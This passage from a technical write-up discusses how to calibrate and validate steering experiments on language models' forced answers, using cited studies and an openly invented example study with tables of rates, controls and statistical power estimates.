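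Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested contextual calibration on Llama-3.1-8B. It raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points on four sets of yes-or-no questions, but lowered it by 10 to 14 points on four sets of four-option questions and made the model's choice of letters less even. The chat version of the model lost less than 2 points on the four-option questions. Their own method subtracts averages computed on a small set of questions in which each answer is right equally often. When they applied averages from one prompt format to another, at least 80% of the benefit survived in only 65 of 624 cases. An experimenter who changes the answer prefix should therefore measure the new prefix's leaning.

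Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also tested contextual calibration in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, where models rated texts on numbered scales. With Qwen3-8B, calibration lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. It should also have made the ratings more stable, but the share that changed when the researchers reversed the numbering rose by 3.3 points.

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) examined more extreme cases, where a model gives mostly the same label whatever the input, and found 45 of them among 86 combinations of model and label words. Contextual calibration repaired 16, and a version of Holtzman and colleagues' correction repaired 4. Subtracting the batch average made the two labels about equally common in all 45, but accuracy recovered in only 36. In the other nine, the corrected scores contained no information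 about the input, so a correction can balance the answers without revealing what the model favoured.

None of these methods can correct a prefix whose effect depends on the question. Suppose "My tentative answer is" favours the model's initial guess, adding one logit to A on half of the questions and one logit to B on the other half. The average effect is zero, and a test with an empty question may also show no effect. The correction then changes nothing, and every forced answer is still off by one logit. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that estimating the bias separately for each question can take too many resources to be practical.

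Calibration has a more basic limit in a steering experiment, because dividing by the empty-question probability only subtracts a constant from the log-odds. In the example above, 0.85 − 1.39 = −0.54, which corresponds to a probability of 0.37. If the researcher subtracts the same constant from the steered and unsteered runs, it cancels, and the feature's effect in logits doesn't change. If she measures a separate constant with the steering on, she can erase a real effect. For example, if a feature adds one logit to A on every question, it also adds one on the empty question, so the correction removes the effect. Calibration may give a better reading of the model's answers, but it doesn't replace the four conditions.

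### Testing a claim about an early decision

The remaining checks are easiest to follow in a single study, which is invented here along with all its figures. A researcher gives a reasoning model 400 questions with two options each. She cuts each trace after its first tenth and finds a direction in the activations that separates traces that will end in A from traces that will end in B. When she inserts "My tentative answer is (" and steers towards A, the model chooses A 74% of the time, compared with 30% in ordinary runs. She concludes that the direction carries the model's early decision. She then runs these checks:

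| Test | A without steering | A with steering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free continuation | 30% | 42% | 12 |
| "My tentative answer is (" | 50% | 74% | 24 |
| Five other answer prefixes | 44–57% | 66–79% | 19–25 |
| Prefill leaning towards A | 85% | 94% | 9 |
| Prefill leaning towards B | 18% | 37% | 19 |
| Filler of the same length, then "(" | 49% | 72% | 23 |
| 20 random directions, on average | 50% | 51% | 1 |
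| Steering that stops before the prefill | 50% | 59% | 9 |
| Steering that stops at the cut, then free continuation | 30% | 32% | 2 |

The first two rows show the four conditions. Comparing them gives an effect of 24 points with the prefill and 12 without it, instead of the apparent 44. The results still support the claim that the direction influences the answer.

The other five prefixes give similar effects, so the result doesn't depend on the word "tentative". Ballon and colleagues similarly found that their overall patterns held with different stopping prompts. The prefixes could still share a bias, since all of them elicit an early answer. Small differences between prefixes may also be due to chance. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same prompt twice with random sampling on ten recent models, between 0% and 16% of the ratings changed. In four of those models, reversing the numbering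 did not cause significantly more changes than repeating the prompt. The researcher therefore needs repeat runs with one prefix before she compares several.

**Prefills that favour opposite answers.** To test whether steering merely strengthens whichever answer the prefill favours, she might write "The first option looks better, so my answer is (" and then the same sentence with "second". Steering makes A more common after both, by about one logit each time. The increases in percentage points differ (9 and 19) because the starting rates differ. If steering only strengthened the prefill's answer, B would have become more common after the second sentence, so the result is consistent with the claim that the direction favours A in particular.

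**Filler text.** Replacing the prefill with filler of the same length, followed by the same open bracket, gives almost the same rates. The meaning of "My tentative answer is" therefore explains little of the rise from 30% to 50%, which seems to come from stopping the model early or from the bracket. Trying more than one kind of filler helps, because random tokens and reasoning about another question had different effects in Ballon and colleagues' experiments.

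**Random directions.** Pushing the activations equally far in random directions has almost no effect on average, so the 24 points aren't a general result of disturbing the model. The researcher should make this comparison at several strengths. McKenzie and colleagues tried ten steering strengths and found that the restarts they were studying were most common in a narrow intermediate range. However, a direction can have more effect than random ones without representing a decision. The researcher's direction might simply make the letter A more likely, which she could test by asking for the words of the chosen option instead of its letter.

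So far she has steered while the model processed the prefill and chose its answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly. She now steers only the tokens before the prefill. The model stores intermediate results for those tokens and reuses them later. She has to keep the steered versions, because recomputing them without steering would undo the intervention. The effect falls from 24 points to 9, so most of the original result came from steering during the prefill and the answer. The remaining effect supports a smaller claim, that the state before the prefill can influence the forced answer.

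**Free continuation after early steering.** Finally, she steers the first tenth of the trace, switches the steering off and lets the model finish its reasoning. The share of runs that end in answer A rises from 30% to 32%. With 400 runs in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the change is about −4 to +8 points, so she can't rule out a modest effect, but she has no good evidence of one. She has shown that the direction can change the model's answer when she stops it early, but not that it changes the final answer. Her results therefore don't support the claim that the model commits to an answer early. A rise to 45% would have been good evidence that the early state helps determine the final answer, though not that this direction is what normally does so.

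### What the checks cost

The invented study has 42 conditions, 20 of them for the random directions. With 400 runs per condition, that makes 16,800 runs. Most need only one new token after the prefill. The model has to finish its reasoning only in the three free-continuation conditions, which total 1,200 runs.

Statistical power is a bigger problem, because an interaction combines the noise of four rates. In the example with 20%, 22%, 65% and 70%, the researcher would need about 1,400 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point effect with the prefill, at the usual 5% significance level. She would need about 6,500 per condition for the 2-point effect without the prefill, and about 6,700 for the 3-point interaction. If the four rates are equally noisy, detecting an interaction half as large as the feature's effect takes eight times as many runs per condition as detecting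 the effect.

These figures assume that the runs are independent and that she records only the chosen letter. She can reduce them by using the same questions in every condition and reading the token probabilities, but free continuations still need repeated sampling. With so many comparisons, a few will probably look significant by chance, so she should choose the main one before she sees the results. The last row of the table is the natural choice for a claim about an early decision.

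A researcher who can steer a model can normally insert text too, so models that don't accept prefills are less of a problem here than for forced answers in general. But if she wants to test whether her result holds for a closed model, and its API rejects prefills and gives no access to activations, she can run only the condition with neither prefill nor steering. She could put "Answer:" in the user's message instead, but this may not have the same effect she measured for the prefill.
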